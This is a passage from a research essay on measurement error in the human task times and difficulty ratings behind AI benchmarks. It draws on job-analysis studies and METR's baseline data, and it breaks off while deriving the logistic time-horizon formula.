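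Experts agreed only moderately when they judged what AI can do. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 52 AI researchers and engineers to rate 844 tasks from ordinary occupations, such as analysing a borrower's financial statements. At least two experts rated each task from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.54 for how far current AI could do the task alone and 0.51 for how much human involvement it would need. Shao and colleagues also reviewed the ratings to keep the standard deviation for each task at or below one point, so the experts' unprompted agreement may have been lower. These experts rated difficulty for AI directly, which is what benchmark users ultimately want to know, but their agreement fell short of Krippendorff's threshold. This is a reason to start from how long tasks take humans, because timing people can settle disagreements.

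### The range of tasks

Reliability falls when a suite is narrowed to its long tasks, and it falls further for estimates than for baselines. The illustrative values in the following table assume that the logarithms of the true lengths are spread evenly over each range and that errors are the size METR found. The variance of an even spread is its width squared, divided by 12. The range from 2 to 16 hours spans a factor of 8, whose natural logarithm is 2.08, so the variance of the logarithms of the true lengths is 0.36. A single estimate has an error variance of 1.05², or 1.10, so its reliability is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 1.10), or about 0.25.

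| True lengths | One estimate | One baseline | Three baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 2 to 16 hours | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

A designer who asked one expert to estimate the length of every task in a suite ranging from 1 second to 30 hours could correctly report a reliability of 0.91, but most of that reflects telling seconds from minutes and minutes from hours, which takes little expertise. Among the tasks of 2 to 16 hours, error would account for three quarters of the variance in the same expert's estimates.

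If one task truly takes 4 hours and another takes 8, a single estimate for each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With three baselines for each task, that would happen about one time in seven. If the tasks took 10 minutes and 10 hours, even single estimates would almost never reverse them.

A benchmark would need about seven baselines per task, or twelve independent estimates, to reach a reliability of 0.8 among tasks that take 2 to 16 hours, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

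Shao and colleagues show how much the choice of tasks matters. Besides the experts, they asked 1,500 workers how much they would like AI to take over tasks in their jobs. Differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the variance in the answers, after allowing for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Shao and colleagues then kept the 238 tasks on which workers disagreed least and whose average ratings lay furthest from the middle. In the existing answers for those tasks, the share rose to 41%. Part of the rise comes from selecting for agreement, and part from the wider spacing of the tasks' average ratings.

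This makes the job-analysis figures hard to compare with those for AI benchmarks. A job analyst compares tasks within one job, which may differ only moderately in difficulty, whereas the tasks in METR's suite take from seconds to more than a day. A reliability of 0.37 among a dental assistant's tasks could reflect better judgement than 0.9 across METR's whole suite. The standard deviation of the error is better for comparing benchmarks because it doesn't depend on the range of tasks. It also determines how far noise distorts a model's time horizon.

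### Is disagreement always error?

Some work psychologists object to counting all disagreement between raters as error, as this section has done so far, because people in the same job really do different work. Lievens, Sanchez and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of consensus among competency ratings of the same occupation*, describe this as job crafting, in which people reshape a job to suit their skills and goals. They cite an earlier study of assistant public defenders who had the same boss and similar cases but worked very differently, depending on their previous experience. If two of these defenders rate the importance of a task differently, both ratings may be correct.

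Lievens and colleagues had 192 people in 64 occupations rate how much various competencies mattered in their work. Reliability averaged 0.67 but ranged from 0.18 in one occupation to 0.95 in another. People agreed less in occupations that involve complex information and more in those that involve operating equipment or dealing directly with the public, where rules and onlookers leave less room for a personal approach. Together, the characteristics of the occupations accounted for 25% of the variance in agreement.

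That 25% means that a quarter of the variation between occupations in how closely people agree is associated with the kind of work they do. It doesn't mean that a quarter of all disagreement reflects real differences in how people work. Such differences would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary error if complex jobs are harder to rate. Lievens and colleagues also limit their conclusions to ratings of competencies, not tasks.

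Other evidence is less favourable to the objection. *Modeling Error Variance in Job Specification Ratings* analysed ratings of the knowledge, skills and abilities a job requires, made by 381 raters at three levels in five organisations. If disagreement came from real differences in the work, the raters' organisation or level should explain some of it. But organisation, level and demographic characteristics didn't explain why raters ordered the requirements differently. The disagreement came from unexplained differences between individuals. This isn't conclusive, since two people at the same level of the same organisation can still work differently.

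Job analysts have trouble settling the matter because, as Weekley and colleagues note, they have no gold standard, or unambiguously correct description of a job, to check ratings against. Benchmark designers can check ratings by timing people, and the times show that the objection is largely right for baselines.

If one baseliner finishes a task in 20 minutes and another in an hour, both times are accurate to the second. The standard deviation of 0.78 therefore reflects real variation between people and attempts, with very little measurement error. Some people are faster at everything. One may have seen a similar bug last month, and another may lose half an hour to a wrong first guess. METR can't easily tell these causes apart because nobody can attempt the same task twice without remembering the solution, whereas a job analyst can at least ask the same person to rate a task again.

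Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the number is for. METR wants the typical time for a group of people, and each baseliner is a sample from that group, so for this purpose the variation is sampling noise. More baselines make the estimate of the typical time more certain, but they don't bring people's times closer together. Even if a task's true length were known to be exactly 12 hours, with METR's standard deviation about one successful baseliner in ten would finish it in less than four and a half hours, and one in ten would need more than 32. An employer couldn't predict how long a particular employee would take from the 12-hour figure alone.

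Two people can estimate different times for the same task because at least one of them is wrong, or because they have different workers in mind. Someone who pictures a maintainer of METR's code might give 5 minutes for the missing-folder fault, while someone who pictures an outside contractor might give 80, and the baselines would support both estimates. The geometric mean is 20 minutes, which is wrong for both workers. Asking ten more people would not fix this unless they all had the same kind of worker in mind.

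## How the choice of rater changes the rating

Job analysts who want difficulty ratings can ask the people who hold a job, their supervisors or a trained outsider, and they call this the choice of rater source. Benchmark designers face the same choice and often make it based on cost, but it can matter a great deal. When METR compared two kinds of people on the same tasks, one group took about twelve times as long as the other.

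### Why trained analysts agree more

*Determinants of Interrater Reliability of Job Analysis* (Voskuijl and van Sliedregt, 2002) pooled 91 published reliability coefficients, which averaged 0.59. Trained job analysts had the highest reliability, at 0.76, and were also more reliable than job holders in Dierdorff and Wilson's corrected figures. Analysts who had direct contact with the job reached 0.87, compared with 0.71 for those who worked from a written description.

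These figures seem to describe single raters, because Voskuijl and van Sliedregt concluded that averaging as few as two to four untrained raters could raise reliability to 0.80. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that it takes nearly three analysts working from a written description to match the reliability of one who has seen the job.

Part of the analysts' advantage probably comes from having the same idea of what each point on the scale means. An analyst who has rated forty jobs can compare each new one with the others, while a job holder may know only one job and have to invent a standard. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010) describes a survey that asks what level of strength people need to perform their job, but doesn't specify whether "perform" means doing the job barely adequately or doing it well. Two people who know the job equally well could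 give different answers. Voskuijl and van Sliedregt found higher reliability on scales with defined levels, which fits this explanation.

Neither training raters nor having them watch the work made a significant difference among students and ordinary members of an organisation, even though training can teach a common standard and watching the work gives raters facts that a description leaves out. Perhaps their training was too short, or watching a job helps only people who already know what to look for. The meta-analysis also compares different studies, and researchers who paid for site visits may have been more careful in other ways.

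Reliability averaged 0.62 for ratings of work behaviours but only 0.29 for ratings of tasks, which is discouraging for benchmark designers because they need a rating for each task. Dierdorff and Wilson report a much higher uncorrected reliability for tasks, 0.77, but a similar one, 0.31, after correcting to five raters.

### When analysts agree but may be wrong

In O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations, job holders rate tasks and work activities, while trained analysts rate the skills and abilities an occupation requires. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, explain that job holders know their daily duties better, whereas analysts probably understand abstract concepts such as inductive reasoning better. Eight analysts rate each occupation. In the latest batch of 78 occupations, their pooled ratings had a median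 reliability of 0.98, which corresponds to about 0.86 for a single analyst.

Some of this agreement is easy to reach, since a tax preparer obviously needs oral comprehension more than peripheral vision. Analysts can also consult the previous average ratings for occupations that O\*NET has covered before. Burgoyne and Reeder think agreement may be slightly lower for new occupations because they have no previous ratings to consult.

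The analysts also all rely on the same packet of written material. According to the National Research Council, they never watch or interview anyone in the occupation. O\*NET's researchers limit the packet to the activities and working conditions that seem relevant and that job holders rated as important enough. If the packet leaves out something that matters, all eight analysts will miss it and may agree more closely as a result.

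Two members of the Council's panel wanted O\*NET to suspend the analysts' ratings, at least temporarily. Sanchez and Autor (2010), in *Dissent*, point out that agreement doesn't imply validity. They also show that simple formulas based on job holders' ratings of activities and working conditions can predict the analysts' ratings, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.98. Where the correlation is near 0.98, the analysts' ratings add almost nothing to the job holders' ratings.

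It is less clear how much the final ratings depend on who gives them. Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge (2006), in *A Comparison of Incumbent and Analyst Ratings of O\*NET Skills*, found that job holders and analysts gave very similar ratings across a large sample of occupations. Job holders rated somewhat higher and agreed less with one another, but the researchers considered the differences too small to matter in practice, so O\*NET chose analysts partly because of cost. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* also found that job holders tended to give higher ratings, but reports low agreement between raters and raises doubts about the quality of the database.

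### Whether experience helps

Weekley and colleagues tested the accuracy of ratings against job performance rather than raters' opinions. They asked 1,533 people how important various personality traits were in a job, then checked whether the traits rated as important predicted performance among about 12,000 employees. For example, if raters are right that dependability matters more than independence, dependability scores should predict performance better.

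The correlation between a trait's rated importance and its predictive power averaged 0.43 for supervisors and 0.29 for job holders. It was 0.40 for raters who said they knew the job extremely well and 0.22 for everyone else. Years in the job or the industry made no significant difference to the average correlation, which was slightly higher for the less experienced raters on both measures.

The evidence for the supervisors' advantage is weaker than it looks. Each correlation is based on only 16 to 21 traits, and job holders did better than supervisors in one of the four job families, retail managers. The performance scores also came from supervisors, who may share ideas about what makes a good employee even if those ideas are wrong.

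Other studies also found little benefit from experience. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* covers 38,041 US federal employees in 61 occupations. Agreement was below acceptable levels in nearly every case, and was barely higher among people with longer service. The study's preferred explanation is that one job title often covers several kinds of work. *O\*NET or NOT?* compared 53 secretaries and graduate teaching assistants with 87 people who had never done either job. The job holders rated the required abilities with less overall error, but they didn't agree with one another significantly more than the other raters did.

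Benchmark designers often describe their raters by years of experience. The findings above suggest asking whether a rater knows the specific kind of task being rated, though they concern traits and abilities, not completion times. A "software engineer" with five years of experience could have spent them building websites, which would be little help with a molecular simulation.

### The equivalent raters in AI benchmarks

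| Rater | Example | Closest source in job analysis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | METR's contractors | Job holder | They are new to the task and supply a time, not an opinion |
| Reads the task | OpenAI's developers for SWE-bench Verified | Analyst with a written description | They also saw the accepted fix |
| Wrote the task | FrontierMath's mathematicians | None | Job analysts don't invent the tasks they rate |
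| Tests the task before release | METR's staff in trial runs | Analyst with direct contact | They do the work instead of watching it |
| Maintains the project | Maintainers of METR's own code | Experienced job holder | Few |

Only the maintainer is a close match, and the other rows are analogies at best. A METR contractor does the work, as a job holder does, but a job holder has usually done it many times. GDPval's task writers are a mixed case because they wrote the tasks but also have years of practice in the occupation.

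Someone who has worked through a benchmark task may estimate its length better than someone who has only read it. The gap between 0.87 and 0.71 among job analysts is only indirect evidence for this, because Voskuijl and van Sliedregt measured consistency, not accuracy, and their raters weren't estimating minutes. METR may already have the data to test the idea, by checking whether its estimates from trial runs came closer to later baselines than its estimates from similar tasks.

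### Contractors and maintainers

METR has compared two rater sources directly. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requested fixes or changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, which made six tasks. The repository's maintainers had done these tasks in their normal work, and METR recorded how long they took. It then asked outside contractors to do the same tasks. Maintainers scored the results as they would a colleague's work, giving 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

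Only four tasks have times from both groups.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

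The geometric mean of the ratios is about 12, but this is a rough figure. The contractor who changed the weighting hadn't produced an acceptable solution after 113 minutes, so the real gap for that task is larger. The contractor on the two-part issue did a slightly different version of the task. The two comparisons without these problems are both on jobs that took a maintainer about five minutes, so a small timing error would change the ratio considerably. If the missing-folder task had taken the maintainer seven minutes instead of five, the ratio would drop from 16 to 12.

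The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20. The extra time looks more like a fixed period spent getting to know the project than the result of working twelve times more slowly. Some contractors had to learn about DVC, a tool the project relied on, and others needed a reminder of what bootstrapping meant. If getting to know a project always takes about 80 minutes, an outsider would take 17 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute job but only about 1.3 times as long on a four-hour one. One of the six tasks took a maintainer 235 minutes and would have been a good test of this, but there is no contractor time for it.

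SWE-bench Verified offers a little more evidence that missing context adds a fixed amount of time to a task. In its lowest time band, baseliners new to the code took about eight times METR's assigned time. But on two bugs in the 1–4 hour band, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120. With so few bugs, the pattern could be chance. The added time could also grow with the task, since a major redesign may depend on years of knowledge about why the code was written as it was.

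Context affected how people judged solutions as well as how fast they produced them. When several maintainers marked the same work, their marks correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. Maintainers also marked faster, taking 3.5 minutes per solution while contractors took 8. As with the job analysts, the more consistent raters probably shared a standard. Maintainers regularly decide which changes to accept into this code, while contractors have to guess what the maintainers would accept.

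### What a "two-hour task" means

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may recognise a bug from an earlier one, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. One issue's description was little more than a note that a statistical procedure didn't currently reweight runs, but a maintainer would know which weights were involved and why they mattered.

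Most tasks in METR's suite need much less of this inside knowledge. "Two hours" means that a skilled outsider, starting from the instructions, typically needs two hours if they succeed. Dividing that time by twelve to estimate an insider's time would be wrong, because there may be little inside knowledge to have. An insider would probably still be somewhat faster, because in the 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things such as set up port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic. Someone who did such work every day might finish a two-hour task in about an hour and a half.

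The difference matters more in the other direction, when an employer starts from its own staff's hours. Suppose an engineer needs two hours for a change to code they know well. An outsider might need 3 hours and 20 minutes if getting oriented adds a fixed 80 minutes, or 24 hours if the factor of twelve holds. Either way, the change would be longer than two hours on METR's scale, so an employer shouldn't expect a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed at half of the jobs that take its own engineers two hours.

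METR's results with AI models support this reading. METR ran three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) on the same issues, and they did worse than the maintainers' times would predict but about as well as the contractors' times would. In about 30 attempts, the models never fully succeeded at adding the comments, the five-minute job that took a contractor an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone with little context. But the models' weaknesses differed from the contractors', since the models knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

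The distinction should matter less for very long tasks, because a person can pick up context along the way. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to settle in and start being productive.

### Criticism of METR's sample

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's raters are too few and too unrepresentative to show how long tasks take software engineers in general, let alone "humans". The HCAST times came from 563 attempts by 140 people, whom METR found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The 2025 suite kept about three successful baselines per task, many of them from the same people.

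This objection is fair against the word "humans", which METR has used in its public summaries, but weaker against the narrower claim that these are times for skilled outsiders. People drawn from the contacts of an AI research organisation, mostly graduates of leading universities, are probably faster than the average engineer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that it may make the recorded task lengths too short.

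METR gave Witkin no comment before publication, but a January 2026 METR note addresses some of the same points. In it, one of the 2025 paper's main authors describes the baseliners as "skilled professionals" and says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The author accepts that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but argues that applying one convention consistently mattered most. Consistency helps when comparing models with each other, but an employer still can't tell from it whose hours the horizon represents.

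Witkin also uses the maintainers' times as evidence that METR's baselines are too long, possibly by a lot. This overstates the evidence, because METR's internal issues needed far more context than its benchmark tasks do. But he is probably right that the recorded times are too long for in-house engineers. He expects specialists to shorten long tasks the most, since very short ones leave less room for improvement. In the few comparisons with maintainers and on SWE-bench, however, the gaps were largest on the quickest tasks.

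Witkin's other main complaint is about pay. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. The fastest person got another bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that most people had little chance of winning the speed bonus and would do better to take their time.

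On a single task, a contractor can earn more by working slowly. Suppose the contractor earns $75 an hour and the average time is two hours. Succeeding in two hours pays $150 in wages and a $75 bonus, or $225. Stretching the work to three hours pays $225 in wages and the same bonus, or $300. The contractor gives up a chance at the $150 speed bonus, but with three people competing, that chance is worth about $50 on average, less than the extra $75 in wages.

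But the slower contractor earns only $100 an hour, while the faster one earns $112.50 even without the speed bonus. Anyone with another task waiting would earn more by finishing and moving on. Many contractors probably had other tasks waiting, since the same incentive led some to give up early on difficult ones. Hourly pay may still have slowed some people down, especially on their last task of the day. METR could measure the effect by paying some baseliners a fixed fee for the same tasks.

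## Why ratings run too high or too low

Hourly pay is one of several things that could bias recorded times in the same direction, and collecting more times wouldn't correct that bias. Work psychologists have long suspected that job ratings contain shared errors of this kind, mostly ones that make a job look more demanding than it is. In AI benchmarks, the errors occur in both directions. Some come from people's judgement, but the best documented one comes from METR's decision to discard failed attempts.

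### What can distort a job rating

*Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) lists 16 psychological processes that could make job ratings inaccurate. The paper draws most of them from research on other judgements, such as those made in job interviews and performance appraisals, and offers them as hypotheses for job analysts to test.

| Group | Sources of inaccuracy |
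|---|---|
| Social influence | Conformity, drift to extreme views in group discussion, loss of motivation |
| Self-presentation | Managing others' impressions, giving socially desirable answers, giving the answers a researcher seems to want |
| Limits on processing information | Overload, mental shortcuts, thinking of a job only as a broad type |
| Biases in processing information | Carelessness, irrelevant information, too little information, order and contrast effects, letting one impression colour every rating, leniency or severity, effects of the method |

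Self-presentation usually raises ratings, while irrelevant information can raise or lower them. Conformity mostly makes raters agree more rather than changing the average rating, so it can make bad ratings look reliable.

Much of the list probably doesn't apply to benchmark raters, because most of them work alone and rate tasks that have little to do with their own standing. Mental shortcuts are a more likely problem. One is anchoring, in which people start from a number or impression they already have and adjust it too little. Morgeson and Campion describe an experiment in which raters scored jobs with prestigious titles higher, even after they read information that contradicted the title. A FrontierMath reviewer who sees the author's estimate in hours has an anchor, and so does a METR researcher who estimates a task's length from a similar task.

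Irrelevant information could also skew ratings. Grams and Schwab found that raters scored a banking job above an auditing job when told that the banking job paid more, and below it when told that it paid less. A benchmark rater who knows that every current AI model fails a task might likewise overestimate how long a person would need for it.

Settling disagreements through group discussion can also skew ratings. In a study by Hornsby, Smith and Gupta, raters who had to reach a consensus arrived at a salary of $29,540 for a job. Raters who used the Delphi technique, in which people give their judgements separately and revise them over several rounds, arrived at $28,600. The difference is only about 3%, but it would have cost the employer $940 a year for each position.

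### An experiment on self-presentation

Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (2004), tested whether people inflate descriptions of their own jobs. They analysed survey answers from 431 full-time office clerks at a large US public organisation. Every clerk got the same list of duties, but a random half saw them worded as tasks (for example, "Prepare minutes of meetings") and the other half as abilities ("Ability to prepare minutes of meetings").

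Clerks marked which items were part of their job. In 11 of the 12 areas of the job, those who saw abilities marked significantly more items than those who saw tasks. The average difference was 0.80 items per area, or about half a standard deviation. The difference was largest for teamwork, where clerks marked an average of 8.0 of 10 abilities but 5.2 of 10 tasks.

A job can require an ability that a clerk rarely uses, which might explain part of the gap. But the survey also included 14 invented items, such as checking documents against standards that the organisation didn't have. Clerks claimed about two of these when the survey presented them as abilities and about one when it presented them as tasks. Since none of the invented items belonged to the job, its actual requirements can't explain this difference.

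Morgeson and colleagues then gave the survey to 36 supervisors and 12 trained job analysts, who had no reason to make the clerks' job sound impressive. They marked abilities and tasks about equally often. This suggests that the clerks were presenting themselves favourably, although with 48 people there was only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in any one area.

Job analysts could easily miss this inflation in the figures they normally use. In 10 of the 12 areas, clerks who saw abilities gave lower average ratings for frequency, because the extra items they said they used were minor and they rated those items low. Interrater reliability would not have revealed the inflation either, unless some clerks inflated their answers more than others.

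A small change in wording altered the clerks' answers, but the experiment could not measure how far either version was from the truth because nobody had a correct list of the clerks' duties. The clerks also had little to gain, as the organisation had told them it was only updating its records for job-related examinations. Morgeson and colleagues expect more inflation when pay is at stake.

They suggest that ratings of abilities are inflated more partly because abilities are harder to check than tasks. If so, a label like "research level" should be easier to inflate than an estimate in hours, which somebody could check by timing the work. But most benchmark raters aren't describing their own work. The developers who rated SWE-bench bugs were closer to the supervisors and analysts, so self-presentation is unlikely to have distorted their time bands.

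### Raters who don't read carefully

People can also claim an invented duty because they aren't paying attention. Morgeson and Campion describe a 1986 study by Green and Stutzman, who gave 290 job holders a questionnaire that mixed five irrelevant tasks with 115 real ones. Of the 290, 57% said they spent time on tasks they could not have performed. Those who claimed none of these tasks agreed with each other more closely on the rest of the questionnaire, so the check did pick out better raters. But people's results on the check had no apparent relation to how well they knew the job.

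Careless raters may also rate real duties too high. *Pay Attention! The Liabilities of Respondent Experience and Carelessness* (Morgeson, Spitzmuller and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 108 managers at a government agency and included three duties that nobody there had, such as quality audits. The managers gave these an average importance of 2.86 out of 5. Those who rated the invented duties higher also tended to rate the real ones higher, with an average correlation of 0.45. Some of them may have read every item and been generous rather than careless, but an analyst would want to identify them either way. Years of experience made almost no difference to how the managers rated the invented duties.

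Invented items don't work as well for time estimates, because even a made-up task would take some amount of time. The nearest equivalent would be to mix in a few tasks that several people have already been timed completing. OpenAI's entry test for its SWE-bench developers relied on its own engineers' labels, not measured times.

### Where AI ratings could be too high

Benchmark authors have a clearer motive to inflate difficulty ratings than hired annotators do. A mathematician who writes a problem for FrontierMath's Tier 4 knows what rating Epoch AI hopes to see. Morgeson and Campion predict more inflation when the truth is unclear, the audience has high status and the rater cares about the outcome. All three conditions could apply to a mathematician estimating how many hours an expert would need to find the key idea.

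An author might also underestimate a problem's difficulty, because a problem looks easier to someone who already knows the trick. There seems to be no published evidence on which effect is stronger. The experiment on clerks is only an analogy, since the clerks described their jobs, not puzzles they had invented. Epoch AI could find out which is stronger by timing mathematicians on a sample of problems, without showing them the solutions, and comparing their times with the authors' estimates.

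METR's recorded times are also longer because the contractors lack context. This is a bias only if the times are used to estimate how long a project's regular staff would take.

Ratings can also run too high when designers choose tasks because they look long. Suppose METR wants tasks of more than 8 hours and picks them from a pool of mostly shorter ones. Some of its picks will be shorter tasks that somebody overestimated, and these will outnumber the long tasks it missed because somebody underestimated them. The tasks it picks will therefore be shorter on average than their recorded lengths. METR has a reason to search for long tasks, because it described the shortage of tasks over two hours as a growing problem in a January note.

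### Do people underestimate how long work takes?

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when similar work has overrun before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the "planning fallacy," and software projects are notorious for it. If the people who estimate benchmark tasks imagine the work going smoothly, their estimates will be too short. But software projects also overrun because requirements change or someone leaves the team, which doesn't happen in a benchmark task with fixed instructions.

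METR has some direct evidence from a randomised trial that recorded both forecasts and actual times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before starting each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for that task, with equal probability.

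The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

The developers' forecasts were much more accurate for tasks they did without AI. For these 110 tasks, they forecast an average of 106 minutes and took about 100, a figure calculated from the overall average of 2.0 hours and the unadjusted 34% gap between tasks with and without AI. On average, then, these experienced developers didn't underestimate work on familiar code when they did it without AI. For the 136 tasks on which they could use AI, they forecast an average of 87 minutes and took about 135.

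Two features of the trial could have hidden some underestimation. The developers dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard, and they had probably underestimated those 11 the most. Becker and colleagues also asked for tasks of no more than two hours. Longer tasks leave more room for surprises, so the forecasts might have been worse for a 20-hour task.

Individual forecasts were only moderately accurate, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. Becker and colleagues still found them useful as difficulty ratings. By chance, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder. Their average forecast time without AI was 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the other tasks. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%, so this well-known result depends partly on human difficulty ratings.

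The developers also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings. They ranked the tasks roughly correctly but misjudged the size of the effect, and a correlation can't detect that error.

They probably judged their unaided work better because they had years of practice at it. They had much less chance to learn how much time AI saved, because nobody did the same task both ways. Many benchmark raters have the same problem. A METR researcher estimating a contractor's time, or a SWE-bench developer imagining an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code, is judging somebody else's work and may never find out how long it takes. Their estimates could easily be far off, but the trial doesn't indicate in which direction.

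People were more reliable when they reported time they had just spent. On tasks with screen recordings, the developers' reported times implied a 24% slowdown, and the length of the recordings implied 25%. This is reassuring for benchmarks that ask people to log their hours as they work, but less so for GDPval, whose task writers report how long the tasks take on the job.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

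METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. These problems also affect human baselines, since METR's contractors choose their tasks, and it is harder to define how long a task takes a human once people routinely work with AI.

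METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes from the second trial that newer models appear to speed developers up, probably by more than the raw results show. The forecasts developers made in early 2025 may therefore have become more accurate because AI improved, without their judgement getting any better. METR still doesn't trust people to measure such effects on themselves. When it introduced a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) said the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents struggle with complex numerical questions.

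### The times METR discards

METR keeps only successful attempts, which makes recorded task lengths shorter because slow people are more likely to give up or run out of time. Kwa and colleagues counted 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded.

If METR's baseliners were scored like an AI model, by fitting a curve to their successes and failures, they would have a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half. This means that a professional METR hired for a task with a recorded length of 90 minutes had roughly an even chance of completing it. By this measure, o3 had overtaken the baseliners in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

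The result shows that a task's recorded length is the typical time of the people who succeeded, who may be a minority of those who tried. It doesn't mean that professionals can't do two-hour tasks, since METR attributes many of the failures to missing expertise or to people quitting to earn more elsewhere.

METR acknowledges in its January note that counting failed attempts would raise the estimates of task length. One way to count them is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends while some patients are still alive. If someone gives up on a task after three hours, survival analysis treats this as evidence that they would have needed more than three hours.

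The effect of discarding failed attempts depends on why people failed. The table shows an extreme case in which everyone would eventually succeed but has to stop after 8 hours, the most METR paid for in its 2025 work. It assumes people's times vary as much as METR found among its successful baseliners.

| True length | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
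| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

Discarding failures would hardly change the measured length of a 2-hour task but would cut that of an 8-hour task almost in half. A 16-hour task would look only slightly longer than an 8-hour one, because METR would record times only for the fastest fifth of people.

At the other extreme, people might fail only because they chose a task outside their field. Discarding their attempts would then improve the estimate, since METR wants to know how long the task takes someone with the right expertise. The truth is probably in between. METR has screen recordings of the attempts, so it could check how many people were making progress when they stopped.

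The practice also affects whose times METR keeps. If only the strongest contractors can finish the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks will come from stronger people than the times for easy tasks. This would produce the pattern ErnestScribbler suspected, even if METR assigned contractors to tasks at random.

Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, so the effect on them is indirect. If a researcher bases an estimate on the recorded time of a similar task, and that time is too short because METR discarded failed attempts, the estimate will probably be too short as well.

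### The choice of average

METR's use of the geometric mean also shortens its task lengths. METR says in its note that the ordinary mean would make them about 25% longer. The expected difference would be a third if METR had many completion times for each task, but it usually has only a few. With four successful baselines, the expected difference is about 26%, and with only one, the two averages are identical.

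An employer using METR's task lengths to estimate labour costs should probably add more than 25%. The slowest attempts raise the arithmetic mean the most, and many of them may be among the failed attempts that METR discards.

### The net direction

The evidence suggests that METR's measured task lengths somewhat understate how long skilled outsiders take, especially on tasks that fill most of a working day. Discarding failed attempts and recruiting mostly graduates of leading universities both lower the measured lengths. Hourly pay may have raised them, but nobody has measured by how much. On tasks of a few minutes, the time spent reading instructions could matter more than any of these factors.

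The same lengths are probably too long for people who already know a project, at least for small jobs. Including failures would correct the outsiders' times but make them an even worse guide to how long insiders take.

The evidence doesn't show whether the task lengths METR estimated, or the difficulty tiers benchmark authors chose, run too high or too low. Estimates may be too low because estimators imagine the work going too smoothly, or too high because designers looking for long tasks pick ones that somebody overestimated. Most of METR's tasks of 8 hours or more have estimated lengths, so the direction of the bias is least certain for the tasks that matter most in measuring the newest models.

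## How rating errors change one model's time horizon

A bias shared by all task lengths shifts every horizon by the same factor. Random errors make some lengths too long and others too short, and they cancel only partly across the 228 tasks. This is because METR reads the horizon off a curve fitted to all the tasks, and these errors change the curve's shape.

### The logistic model

Kwa and colleagues describe each AI model with a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

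p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

- p is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task.
- t is the task's length, the human time METR recorded for it.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm, and e is its base.

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

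horizon at success rate q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

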